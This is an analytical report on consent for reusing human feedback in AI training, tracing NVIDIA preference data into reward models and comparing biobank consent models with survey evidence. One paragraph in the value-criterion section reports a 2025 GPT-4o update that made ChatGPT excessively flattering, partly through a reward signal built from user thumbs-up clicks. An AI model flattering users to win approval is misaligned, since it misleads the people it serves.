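# Consent to AI training uses that cannot be specified when human feedback is collected

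## Why later uses of human feedback cannot be listed in advance

In AI development, human feedback means the ratings, comparisons, corrections and example answers that people supply and developers use to train or test a model. Asking permission for this use is awkward because a developer can keep using the feedback for years, in models that nobody had designed when the person gave it. Ethicists encountered this problem earlier in medicine. Since the 1990s they have debated biobanks, which store biological samples and linked data for many future studies and have to ask donors for permission without knowing what most of those studies will be. That debate produced several forms of consent (broad, tiered, dynamic and meta-consent), which are the obvious ones to borrow for AI. How well they would fit depends on what happens to feedback after someone gives it.

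### From one comparison to a family of models

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators compared chatbot answers for a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA published in March 2025. Each annotator, recruited by the data vendor Scale AI, read a prompt that a member of the public had typed into a chatbot, then two answers from different models. The annotator chose one of six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked both as invalid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Three to five people did this independently for each pair.

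NVIDIA's team then keeps the three judgements that agree most and discards the pair if those three still differ too much. For each remaining pair, it averages the three judgements and rounds the result to a whole number between −3 and 3. The published dataset has 40,476 such pairs, annotated by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions. Its licence lets anyone reuse it, including commercially.

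The next step is the reward model: a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Later in 2025 another NVIDIA project, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), took about 36,000 of these comparisons (it dropped the ties), added some 10,000 from an earlier NVIDIA collection called HelpSteer2 and further pairs that it had generated with other models, and trained a reward model on the lot. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

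P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and if A's score is higher by 2, it predicts that people choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices the annotators made. The reward model can then score answers that no human has read, which is its purpose. The annotator's click has now very slightly adjusted a 72-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

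The reward model is then used to train the model that the public might use. That model writes eight answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the answering model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. NVIDIA ran about 800 rounds of this, then trained the model further in following instructions, mathematics, programming and software repair. Each later stage starts from parameters that the comparisons helped to set.

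Human feedback can also influence models trained later by other developers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the second model does not need the human comparisons used to train the first. Reward models can also serve several purposes and help build other reward models. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere used one reward model for training, evaluation and data filtering. To build it, Cohere relabelled roughly 4 million samples with an ensemble of other reward models, using their predictions of human judgement as labels so that no person had to judge the samples.

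One fact about the technology cuts the other way: comparisons go stale. They work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, as Lambert explains, and Meta's report on its model *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of new comparisons, with fresh ones before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers of an unfamiliar kind. If every comparison were useless within a year, a consent form could carry an expiry date and much of the difficulty would go away. But old comparisons do find new uses. A set that Anthropic released in April 2022 served as the test material for *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), four years on. (That is a research experiment, admittedly, and a much smaller matter than training a leading model.)

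### What can change after collection

NVIDIA's annotation began around August 2024. Even if the company had told its annotators every plan it had then, they would still not have known about many later uses, because almost everything around a comparison can change afterwards: the model it trains, what that model can do, the product, the customer, who holds the data, and what researchers want to know about the annotators.

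Abilities are the hardest of these to foresee. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team removed mathematics and competitive programming from the prompts it used with the reward model, yet scores on both rose. The smaller of its two dedicated reasoning models went from 59.6 to 70.3 on a programming benchmark and from 71.6 to 75.1 on a mathematics competition. These gains are less surprising given that some of the comparisons behind the reward model involved code, and the team credits much of the improvement to shorter, less repetitive answers. The same stage of training lowered the model's score on a test of exact instruction-following from 66.3 to 45.5, which the team had to repair later. Someone who had agreed to "make answers more helpful" would therefore also have helped improve the model's programming and temporarily weaken its instruction-following.

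The product and the customer are open because people other than the annotator settle them in contracts and licences. NVIDIA chose a licence that allows any customer, while Lambert reports that data vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. The annotator has no say in either case. Whether a company trains future models on users' clicks or only uses them to measure current models varies by application, and the company can presumably change its mind.

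Data also moves between competitors. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, but it began training its reward models on public datasets, which included comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). The people who made those comparisons for Anthropic and OpenAI therefore helped improve a Meta product.

In the last kind of change, the contributors themselves become the object of study. HelpSteer2 first published only the mean of several annotators' scores for each answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes with approval that a later update added each annotator's individual ratings. This has scientific value because an average hides honest disagreement, but individual ratings also reveal more about each person. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reexamined two existing collections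 to ask whether the raters had held real preferences. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress among annotators may affect their choices and, through those choices, the finished model, and they propose an audit to look for this effect. All of this may be proper research, but the raters were there to judge models, and the later questions are about how consistent or distressed the raters were.

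### What consent requires, and what specific consent takes for granted

Discussions of the ethics of consent usually start with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code requires that people have the legal capacity to consent, be free to choose without force, fraud or duress, and know enough about the matter to make "an understanding and enlightened decision" (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022, *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*). Writers on research ethics now call these elements capacity, voluntariness and information.

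Medical research traditionally relies on specific consent, which covers only one described study. The researcher explains the study's aims, risks and benefits before it begins, and the person agrees or refuses. This works well for a study of treadmill exercise because the researcher can give a more or less complete list of the risks: injury from exertion, and pain or infection if there are muscle biopsies.

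The procedure takes for granted that somebody is able to describe the use. With a comparison of two chatbot answers, capacity is seldom the trouble, and voluntariness depends on who the person is and what a refusal would cost. Information is what fails, and it fails on both sides of the form. A regulator can force a company to reveal plans that it is hiding. If the company has no plans yet, there is nothing to reveal, and a longer form doesn't help. (Some writers go further and doubt whether consent to AI training can ever be specific or informed, *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) among them.)

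A developer could in principle ask annotators for consent again before each new use, but the training process rarely has clear starting points at which to ask. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the comparisons, the reward models and the safety policies. Asking 6,400 annotators in 77 countries about each use would soon mean a steady stream of requests, many of them to people who stopped doing the work long ago.

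### Why biobanks met the same difficulty

A biobank stores blood, tissue and associated data for later research. When a donor gives a sample, its future uses are often "unknown to all parties" (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024, *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*). For a long time few people worried about this, because researchers tended to regard stored tissue as an object that belonged to a disease or a procedure. That changed in the late 1990s with large genomic projects, patient advocacy and growing commercial interest. By the mid-2000s the general view was that storing and using samples for research required informed consent.

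Specific consent, the existing model, suited biobanks badly. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasons: a biobank may supply dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, keeps samples for years or decades, and recruits donors before anyone has thought of most of the research. Asking every donor again for every project uses money that could have paid for research. Some donors don't reply, which can bias the results, and others get so many requests that they agree out of habit. Most biobanks settled on some form of broad consent, a single agreement to a stated range of uses under continuing oversight.

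Mikkelsen and colleagues also make an argument about risk, which matters more for feedback than the cost does. In a clinical trial, the main danger is physical and comes from the particular study. Once a biobank has its sample, the physical danger is practically over. The remaining risks are that private information leaks or that somebody uses the sample for a purpose the donor would reject. The risk of a leak depends mostly on how the biobank is run, so the donor would learn little about it from a description of any one study.

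All of this applies to feedback almost unchanged, and in places the two fields already overlap. For example, developers of AI models of the brain pool recordings that laboratories collected over decades. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the original terms for such recordings can differ widely. Some prohibit re-identification or malicious use, while others are as broad as "future research on health and disease".

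The most obvious argument for relaxing specific consent in biobanks, as Wiertz and Boldt present it, is that medical progress is a public good. This argument does not carry over so easily to AI training. An improved commercial chatbot may also be a public good, but that needs its own argument, and someone who would give blood to cancer research for free might not feel the same about contributing to a company's next product.

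### Annotators, users and research volunteers

"Contributor" is a convenient word for anyone whose feedback a developer collects, but it covers people who agree under very different conditions.

Paid annotators earn some or all of their living from the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe them as working inside managed production systems, often through crowdwork or contractors. The developer negotiates with the vendor, and the vendor sets the terms for the annotator, who can accept them or give up the task and its pay. Skilled annotators may have somewhat more bargaining power. NVIDIA's vendors required relevant degrees for science tasks and software engineering experience for coding tasks, and Lambert reports that vendors are short of supply, with experts in mathematics and code booked weeks ahead. These experts can probably turn a project down, but they may still be unable to strike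 out a clause about future use.

Ordinary users get no money, and no one negotiates for them. They can decline to click the thumbs-up button and, in theory, they can leave the product. Their problem is that consent to training can be bundled with features they want. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gives examples of complaints from social media, including one from a user who could have a certain email feature only by letting the provider train on all their emails, and one from a user who asked to opt out and was told to send screenshots showing that the company's models held their personal information. The complaints concern messages and posts more than ratings, and a few examples can't show how common the experience is, but they do show that refusing training can mean losing a feature unrelated to it.

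Research volunteers are usually better placed because someone other than the researcher has reviewed the terms. For *RealityTest* (2026), a British study of how people test whether they are talking to an AI, a committee in the government's science and technology department reviewed the ethics and data protection before approval. Participants gave written consent and received at least £12 an hour. Despite being paid, they count as volunteers rather than annotators here because they took part in a study and its terms were reviewed. The consent text promised that only a small number of researchers would see the raw data and that publications would give only aggregate results. But it also allowed use in publications or reports for a fairly open category, "internal or external organisations".

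A single record can involve people in more than one of these positions. Each line of the NVIDIA dataset pairs a chatbot user's prompt with a paid annotator's judgement, and an agreement with one of them does not cover the other.

### A yardstick: information, value and duration

Mikkelsen and colleagues thought it was a mistake to judge every kind of consent by how closely it resembles specific consent. They asked what consent is for and derived three criteria, which the following sections use to evaluate consent.

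The information criterion requires that people learn the relevant risks and benefits, especially informational risk, so that they can decide for themselves whether to take part. It does not require a list of every future study. For example, someone might tell a chatbot about months of bad sleep and then mark the better of two replies. Both the prompt and the record of the person's preference can reveal health problems. The developer cannot name the models that the record will train, but it can state who will store the record, whether other companies may receive it, and whether it might one day publish individual ratings instead of the averages it publishes now. A form that covered those points could satisfy the criterion even though the future uses are unknown.

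The **value criterion** requires that people can judge whether the work fits their personal values and can consent or refuse on that basis. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who supports cancer research on the unspoken assumption that it will never involve cloning human tissue, and then cloning becomes a standard technique. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar, real case involving feedback. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that one contributing factor was an extra reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users who clicked thumbs-up on a kind reply had approved only that reply. Many of them would presumably have objected to a machine that flatters everybody, but they had no way to object through the button.

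The **duration criterion** requires protection for as long as participation lasts, with a meaningful opportunity to reconsider and a right of withdrawal that a person can act on. A formal right is not enough, partly because people forget that they took part. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports interviews with what it calls reluctant data contributors, one of whom felt properly informed when consenting but later found no way to withdraw from certain uses. An annotator whose comparisons are in an openly licensed dataset is in a worse position, because even if NVIDIA deleted its own copy, the copies that others have downloaded and the models they have trained would remain.

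Barnes and colleagues largely agree with the three criteria but add a fourth, balance, which weighs individual autonomy against society's interest in medical progress and the demands of justice. Balance is reasonable to consider, but only after the original three have established how much protection a given kind of consent provides. Wiertz and Boldt object more sharply to the argument that donors need to know about the biobank's governance but not the details of each study. They reply that this treats self-determination as a matter of avoiding harm, when it also includes deciding which research one wants to support.

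That complaint is stronger for feedback. Mikkelsen and colleagues defined the information criterion in terms of risks that depend on the institution, which is one reason broad consent does well by their measure. The risk of someone's ratings leaking also depends on the institution. But many of the objections a contributor might have are to what the trained model later does, and for whom, and good data security doesn't address those. So the value criterion probably has to matter more here than it did for biobanks. Mikkelsen and colleagues favour broad consent, but they found the protection it offers on this criterion "rather shallow".

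## Broad and tiered consent

Broad and tiered consent both ask people to decide once, when they hand over a sample or their data, and nobody asks them later about particular studies. With broad consent, a single answer covers a range of future research. Tiered consent lets people accept or refuse each category of research, such as cancer research or commercial research. International guidelines for biobanks still endorse broad consent as the default, according to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of those guidelines.

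### What a donor signs

In November 2013, all 53 of Germany's medical ethics committees agreed on a model form for broad consent. Strech, Bein and colleagues (2016) later published the form in *A template for broad consent in biobank research*, with an account of how they wrote it. The simplest version is for hospital patients whose leftover blood or tissue could go into a biobank.

The patient reads that the biobank will use the material only for medical research, and that nobody can yet describe all the aims of that research. The research may concern cancer, heart disease, genetic disorders or diseases that are still partly unknown, and it may involve sequencing the patient's whole genome. Storage has no end date unless the biobank fills one in. The patient gives up ownership of the sample and gets no payment or share of any profits.

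Most of the fixed limits concern data handling. Staff replace the patient's name with a code, then recode the data before storing them. Universities, research institutes and companies, in Germany or abroad, can apply for material, but they may use it only for the purpose in their application and may not pass it on. Insurers and employers never receive identifying data. The patient also reads that a leak is still possible, and that the risk grows as researchers link more data.

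Someone other than the donor then has to judge each study. Under the German form, an ethics committee reviews the ethical and legal aspects of every project before the biobank supplies anything for it. *Ethics Reporting in Biospecimen and Genetic Research* treats this review as a separate step from the earlier approval of the biobank and its oversight procedures. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (2025) explains that the later review usually includes a check that the new use stays within what people agreed to, although the German form doesn't list this as a separate question.

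After that, donors hear little. The form has a space for the address of a website about the biobank's activities. The biobank may contact donors to ask for more samples or for permission to link other data, and some biobanks will report a finding that matters for the donor's health. Donors can tick a box to refuse all such contact. None of this is a regular report on which studies have used the sample. Donors can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and then choose whether the biobank destroys the sample or keeps using it in anonymous form.

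Each biobank chooses between two versions of one paragraph of the form. In the first, donors may exclude certain areas of research or forbid the transfer of their material to third parties. In the second, the biobank explains that it cannot handle individual restrictions for logistical reasons, so anyone who doesn't accept all the terms cannot take part. Whether a biobank offers tiered or broad consent can therefore depend on what its database can record.

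The model form is better than the forms many donors signed. Before drafting it, the group compared 30 existing German forms with a list of 41 points drawn from ten research guidelines. The forms covered between 9 and 36 of the points, with a median of 25.5. The right to withdraw appeared in 29 forms, but only 15 dealt with the scope and conditions of the consent, 16 mentioned an ethics committee's opinion or approval, and 9 mentioned future developments. Limits and oversight are supposed to distinguish broad consent from blanket consent, but each was missing from about half the forms.

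### Blanket consent

Blanket consent is a single agreement to any future use, with no limits and no oversight. Thompson and McNamee (2017), in *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, consider it the kind of consent that protects the individual least. They argue that it may be voluntary but isn't informed, and that the right to withdraw is of little use to people who never find out what research is going on. The ethics boards that oversee Dutch clinical biobanks generally refuse blanket consent and insist on consent to a particular area of research, with continuing oversight, according to *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking*.

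People who work in the field still confuse broad consent with blanket consent. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* reports interviews with people involved in Malaysian biobanking. All of them said that their biobanks used broad consent, but the practice they described was closer to blanket consent.

Definitions of broad consent differ. The overview in *‘It is an entrustment’* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2017) allows broad consent to cover research "of any kind at any time" if proper governance is in place. Under that definition, only governance distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), an interview study, uses a stricter definition, under which broad consent typically also restricts the types of research, for instance by ruling out commercial or genetic studies.

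A phrase like "to improve our models" excludes almost no use of human feedback, so limits on its use would have to come almost entirely from oversight. Nobody is in a position to provide that oversight for an openly licensed dataset such as NVIDIA's, because anyone can download the comparisons and train on them without applying to a committee. Whatever the annotators signed, their consent therefore works as blanket consent from the day of publication.

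### Consent to a system of governance

Defenders of broad consent think the donor is choosing to let certain other people decide under certain rules, which they see as a different choice from specific consent rather than a weaker version of it. Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015) state this idea in their title, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*. *Challenges arising when seeking broad consent for health research data sharing*, a study from Thailand, explains that the donor decides, at least in part, to let others such as a data access committee decide. People make similar choices outside medicine. Someone who names an executor in a will doesn't know which disputes the executor will have to settle, but does know who the executor is and roughly what the law allows. That seems to be enough for an informed choice.

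The defence rests mostly on the claim that a donor's main risks depend on how the biobank is run. Mikkelsen and colleagues also use this claim against specific consent, which probably fails their information criterion because it describes one study at a time. They add that asking only once makes it feasible for a biobank to have someone discuss the decision with each donor in person.

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) came to a similar view in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, which compares broad consent with a system of continual online choices. They concluded that broad consent "still holds" as a good ethical solution for biobank research that runs for many years, although they thought biobanks should communicate better.

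Critics object that a donor who doesn't know how the sample will be used hasn't given informed consent. In *Broadening consent*, Hofmann (2009) reviews the standard arguments for broad consent (large benefits, low risks, respect for autonomy and fit with current practice) and finds them flawed. Broad consent is usually conditional on secure handling, a right to withdraw and ethics review of new research. Hofmann thinks these conditions are either so strict that no research could meet them or so loose that they miss the important problems. Broad consent can then, in Hofmann's view, hide serious ethical difficulties and threaten trust in research.

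The governance defence only partly answers this charge. A good account of security, access rules and oversight gives donors most of the information they need to protect themselves from harm, but it doesn't answer Wiertz and Boldt's complaint that people should also be able to decide which research they support.

The comparison with an executor also fails in two ways. People choose their executor, but donors don't choose the committee and will seldom know who sits on it. The rules also change over time. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* points out that broad consent in Europe can last for up to 30 years. In that time, laws, researchers' values and the ways they use data can all change radically. So a donor who consents to a system of governance is partly consenting to a future system that nobody can describe yet.

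Tindana and colleagues offer a more demanding version of the defence. Drawing on fieldwork in Navrongo, Ghana, and Kilifi, Kenya, they argue that donors *entrust* samples to a research institution. The institution therefore takes on duties that it would not have if the samples were gifts, which it could use as it liked. Researchers at the two sites seemed to feel these duties strongly, and some thought that losing the community's trust could threaten their institution's survival. On this account, broad consent is acceptable only where there is a genuine effort to build trustworthy institutions that have good relations with the people who supply the samples.

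Whether the consent is adequate then depends on facts about the institution that no consent form can supply. This seems right, and it makes the governance defence hard to apply elsewhere. A company that alone decides how to use its users' ratings is asking for their trust while also judging whether it deserves it.

### Deep broad consent

Mikkelsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They say ordinary broad consent does too little to keep people out of research they would object to, or to protect them over time. They propose "deep" broad consent, which adds two things to the ordinary version.

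The first is a separate review of scope, in which someone checks whether each proposed study falls within what participants agreed to, regardless of whether it is ethical, legal or practical in other respects. The biobank's administrators can do this, or an ethics board where that is more suitable. They need something to check against, so the original consent form has to name the core values that will guide decisions and any areas of research that are off limits. Reviewers also have to consider minority views when most participants would not object.

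The second addition is continuing information. The biobank regularly writes, perhaps once a year, to every participant who is alive and competent about notable results, newly approved research and, as far as possible, its plans. Many biobanks already do something similar as a courtesy. Mikkelsen and colleagues want to write it into the consent form as a condition. This is an unusually strong term, because if the biobank stopped sending the information, the consent would no longer be valid and the biobank would lose its permission to use the samples.

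If letters went out only when something important had changed, someone would have to guess what each participant considers important, and the letters are meant to make that guess unnecessary. Participants are free to ignore the letters, and Mikkelsen and colleagues expect them to be less tiring than repeated requests for a decision, though they grant that some people may get fed up and leave.

Mikkelsen and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. A tightly defined scope will block some research that donors would have approved if asked, and this problem will probably get worse as methods change. Reviewers also have to judge without consulting the participants, so in borderline cases some people will end up in studies they would have refused.

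Barnes and colleagues object that continuing information raises much the same worries about cost and feasibility as asking for consent to every study. This seems overstated, since one yearly letter costs about the same whether the biobank supports five studies or five hundred, and nobody has to chase replies. A bigger weakness is that if the letter reports research the biobank has already approved, a study may have been running for months before a donor hears of it. The donor can then withdraw, but this protects the sample only from later uses. A biobank could mostly avoid this problem by announcing each study some weeks before releasing any material.

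### Tiers, and the donor who rejects cloning

Tiered consent lets each donor set the scope of their consent. Mikkelsen and colleagues list the usual tiers as diseases or groups of diseases, public or private research, identified or anonymous use, broad areas of research, and particular institutions or researchers. When researchers apply for samples, the biobank leaves out those from donors who refused the study's category.

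Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who supports cancer research but would never accept the cloning of human tissue. Under tiered consent, she ticks the box for cancer research and doesn't think to mention cloning. When a laboratory later requests samples for a cancer study that involves cloning, the administrator sees that she agreed to cancer research and releases her tissue.

Nobody has broken a rule. The database records the category she accepted but not her reasons or assumptions, so even a conscientious administrator who wondered about her case couldn't look them up. The other usual tiers don't help, because her objection doesn't depend on whether the laboratory is public or private, or on whether her name is attached to the sample. A tier for cloning would have worked, but only if someone had thought to include one at the start, and the problem is how to handle uses that nobody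 thought of.

Mikkelsen and colleagues count this example against tiered consent and in favour of broad consent, but it supports only the first conclusion. Under ordinary broad consent, the same donor would have agreed to medical research in general, and her tissue would have gone to the same laboratory. Deep broad consent might do better, since the reviewers might recognise cloning as a sensitive case and the yearly letter might alert her to it. But a biobank could also add a scope review and a yearly letter to tiered consent.

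Tiered consent is most harmful when it offers donors distinctions that the biobank can't apply precisely. The clearest example is the choice between public and private research. Much of the medical research in public institutions involves private partners, in roles ranging from occasional consulting to shared ownership of patents. If a donor has refused private research, the biobank can withhold the sample from every mixed project, which rules out a lot of useful research. Otherwise it must decide which projects are public enough, and the donor has less control than the consent form suggested.

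The list may also be unfair, because whoever draws it up decides which differences between studies matter, and people with unusual values may not find theirs on it. A longer list would not easily fix this. Barnes and colleagues cite research on choice overload suggesting that too many options can leave people unable to decide or less happy with their choice, though they note that this may not hold equally in every culture.

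Tiers can still deal with common and predictable objections, of which there are quite a few. The next survey lists seven kinds of research that might trouble donors, including safer abortion methods, human kidneys grown in pigs, and patents for companies.

### What people prefer when they can compare

*Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey sent in June 2014 to 2,654 members of a panel representative of the US population, of whom 1,599 completed it. Respondents read about a fictional biobank, marked whether each of five policies was acceptable, and picked the best and the worst. The policy that the survey called "blanket consent" was a form of broad consent, because a committee would review every project for its benefit to society and for donors' privacy.

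| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended consent with committee review | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| The same, with a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| The same, with easy access to information on current projects and an option to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| The same, with a list of research types that donors can exclude | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Consent to each study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

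The two ends of the range were about equally unpopular, and hardly anyone thought a policy in the middle was the worst. The third policy resembles deep broad consent but lacks the separate review of scope, and the fourth is a kind of tiered consent. Respondents resisted the tiered policy somewhat more than the other two compromises. This is hard to interpret because its description included a warning that it might leave less money for research, and respondents may have been objecting to the expense.

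A one-sentence warning about moral, religious or cultural concerns cut the share of people who found the policy unacceptable from 43.6% to 28.1%, even though it gave donors no new control over their samples. Some people seem to mind an open-ended request less when the person asking is candid about it.

The seven troubling kinds of research also had a large effect on willingness to donate. About two thirds of respondents were willing at first to donate on open-ended terms, but only about half were when they considered that the biobank might use their donation to develop safer and more effective abortion methods. The policy people preferred depended little on which topics bothered them, but it did depend on how many. Those who thought open-ended consent was the worst policy objected on average to 3.57 of the seven topics, compared with 2.07 among those who thought study-by-study consent was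 the worst. Excluding one notorious topic would therefore leave many of the most worried donors with other objections.

In the survey, a third of the respondents who were willing to donate on open-ended terms also called that policy unacceptable. A signature therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a donor approves of the policy, since some would sign despite thinking that the biobank should ask for consent in another way.

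All of these answers were hypothetical, but real decisions also shift when people see alternatives. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2015) reviews ten studies, including an experiment in Houston. Researchers there randomly gave people who were joining genome studies, or their parents, one of three consent forms. The first offered only public release of their genetic data, the second offered public release or none, and the third added release to a restricted database. At first, 83.9% agreed to public release. The researchers later explained all three options to everyone and asked again. This time 53.1% chose public release, 33.1% chose the restricted database and 13.7% chose no release. Evidently some people who first agreed to public release would have preferred a middle option that their form didn't offer.

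### High signing rates and understanding

*High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (Richter, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures from a working clinic. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the team in Düsseldorf gave 390 consecutive outpatients with inflammatory rheumatic diseases a broad consent form for Data Nexus, a European platform that pools routine medical records for research. A team member explained the platform in person, taking up to 15 minutes. Of these patients, 292 (74.9%) signed, and one of those withdrew five months later.

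Richter and colleagues say that the refusals had nothing to do with the content of the form, because the patients who refused at the clinic hadn't read it. Patients mentioned a lack of time or no interest in research, and some took the form home and never brought it back. This is good news for the platform in one way, since nobody read the terms and recoiled. But it also means that the refusals can't tell anyone how the terms would fare with people who read them closely and had doubts. (The same goes for some of those who signed. Six of them ticked none of the boxes.)

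Those boxes make the form partly tiered, whatever its title. Patients could accept or refuse each of eight items, and 228 of the 291 remaining patients accepted them all. The least popular item, which allowed the team to tell patients' other doctors that they were taking part, was accepted by 86.6%. The first item was accepted by 96.6%, and the other ten patients left it blank. It covered the use of patients' data for research, access for universities and for drug and device companies, and the merging of their data with those of other research partners. Patients therefore could not allow access for universities while refusing it for drug companies.

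Richter and colleagues take the result as a sign that patients remain willing when research is done for third parties. A German telephone survey from 2019 makes this hard to accept. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* (Richter, Borzikowsky and colleagues, 2020; the lead author is a different Richter) reports that 793 of the survey's 1,006 respondents approved of donating their health data to research. Of those 793, 96.7% would share the data with universities and public institutes, and 16.6% with industry. The groups and the questions differed, and people with a chronic disease may well feel more warmly towards drug companies. Even so, a gap of 80 percentage points suggests that the answer to the Düsseldorf item depended a good deal on the bundling.

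The Düsseldorf study has a similar problem. Richter and colleagues report that patients agreed to AI-based analysis of their data, but they also note that the consent form doesn't discuss AI in any depth. If so, a signature is weak evidence of what the patients think about AI.

The Düsseldorf figures show that a clinic can ask for broad consent during ordinary appointments, that most patients will give it, and that very few will change their minds in the first months. Richter and colleagues didn't test whether the patients understood what they were agreeing to. Only two of the 291 asked a question about the content or the technology, which could mean that the form was clear or that few people studied it. Richter and colleagues also warn that their signing rate may be an upper limit, since the patients came from a specialist centre and most had been ill for years.

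A Dutch study that tested understanding found that patients were much more likely to agree to broad consent than to understand what it covered. In the same 2020 paper, Richter and Borzikowsky's group describe an online survey in which 5,258 patients read a brochure and a hypothetical broad consent form. Of the 3,708 who had earlier given their attitude to research use of their data, 92.3% said they would consent. But among everyone who had read the documents, only 54.1% correctly identified the range of research that could use their data, and 59.0% knew that outside researchers might use them. The corresponding figures in an earlier survey of 254 German patients were 46.1% and 31.9%. The scoring was strict, with no credit for anyone who endorsed a wrong statement along with the right one. Patients did much better on other questions. For example, 91.6% of the Dutch patients understood that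 they would gain no immediate personal benefit.

These results are a problem for the governance defence in particular. If broad consent is consent to a system, donors most need to understand what the system may do and who may use it. Close to half of the Dutch patients got each of these wrong straight after reading about it.

Participants also forget what they agreed to. In a Swedish study of 930 donors that D'Abramo and colleagues include in their review, 85.9% accepted that regional ethics committees would decide how their blood was used, directly endorsing consent to governance. Yet only 64.5% knew they had consented to give a blood sample, and 31.6% believed they could withdraw. A low withdrawal rate is weak evidence of satisfaction if two thirds of donors don't know they can withdraw. In an American genomic study, more than a quarter of participants didn't remember signing a consent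 form, and 54% couldn't correctly identify who they had agreed to share their data with, but they felt they had understood enough to decide.

Poor understanding isn't inevitable, though. An Italian team gave 430 cancer patients information from several sources before asking for consent, and more than 95% of the answers in the final assessment were correct. In Japan, 76.8% of patients judged the information understandable after a personal conversation, compared with 60% after a brochure and 56.9% after a DVD, although finding information understandable is easier than understanding it. This fits Mikkelsen and colleagues' argument that the main benefit of asking only once is that it frees time for a proper conversation. A hospital that sees a few hundred patients a year for a study can take that time, but a chatbot company with millions of users could hardly give each of them 15 minutes with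 a member of staff, so it would need another way to achieve the same understanding.

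## Dynamic consent and meta-consent

Dynamic consent postpones some of a donor's decisions until researchers can say how they want to use the sample. Participants have an account on a website or app, where they hear about new research and can change what they agreed to earlier. In *Dynamic Consent*, Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017) use the term for "personalised, online consent and communication platforms".

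That definition describes a technology but doesn't specify what decisions people make with it. One biobank might ask for separate agreement to every study, which Wiertz and Boldt call dynamic specific consent. Another might ask for one broad agreement at the start, then use the platform to share news and offer a few settings. Supporters and critics often have different versions in mind, which explains much of their disagreement.

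### What the platform has to do

Suppose a laboratory wants to use a woman's blood from a biobank for a study that nobody had thought of when she gave it. The consent platform has to establish who she is before it can ask her anything. In CHRIS, a long-running health study in the Italian province of South Tyrol, participants fill in their first consent form on a screen at the study centre, with an assistant there to help. After that, they can log in to a password-protected page from home or telephone the centre (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022, *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*).

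Next, the woman has to hear about the new study. The researchers write one description, and the platform sends it to everyone whose samples they want. Wiertz and Boldt describe versions in which she could pick a format, ask the researchers questions, and take a short multiple-choice test to check that she understands. Then she accepts or refuses.

For a donor's answer to have much effect, the consent platform has to record it in terms that other institutions' software can read, and somebody has to check the record before a sample leaves the freezer. A large Australian project on genetic screening based its consent questions on the Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary for permissions. But *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) still lists a link between the consent platform and the systems that release data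 as future work. Without such a link, a donor's refusal takes effect only if a member of staff looks it up.

The platform also needs a rule for the many people who never answer. The Australian project, called Mackenzie's Mission, tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Each partner consented online, and an optional page asked ten questions about future uses of their samples and data. Only 4,288 of the 18,212 participants (23.5%) answered any of them. The others had given broad consent on a different page, and that consent still applied. They included 1,216 people who opened the optional page and left without choosing anything. The software saved their answers as "Unsure", but they too remained under broad consent.

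This silence didn't necessarily mean that people preferred broad consent. Most participants had to find the optional page from a dashboard, where it appeared below their test results, and fewer than a quarter of them filled it in. Another 86 people, most of whom had run into technical trouble, were asked the same questions as a step in enrolment, and 87.2% of them answered. The second group is small, but technical trouble is unlikely to have made people so much more interested in data sharing, so the position of the page probably accounts for most of the gap.

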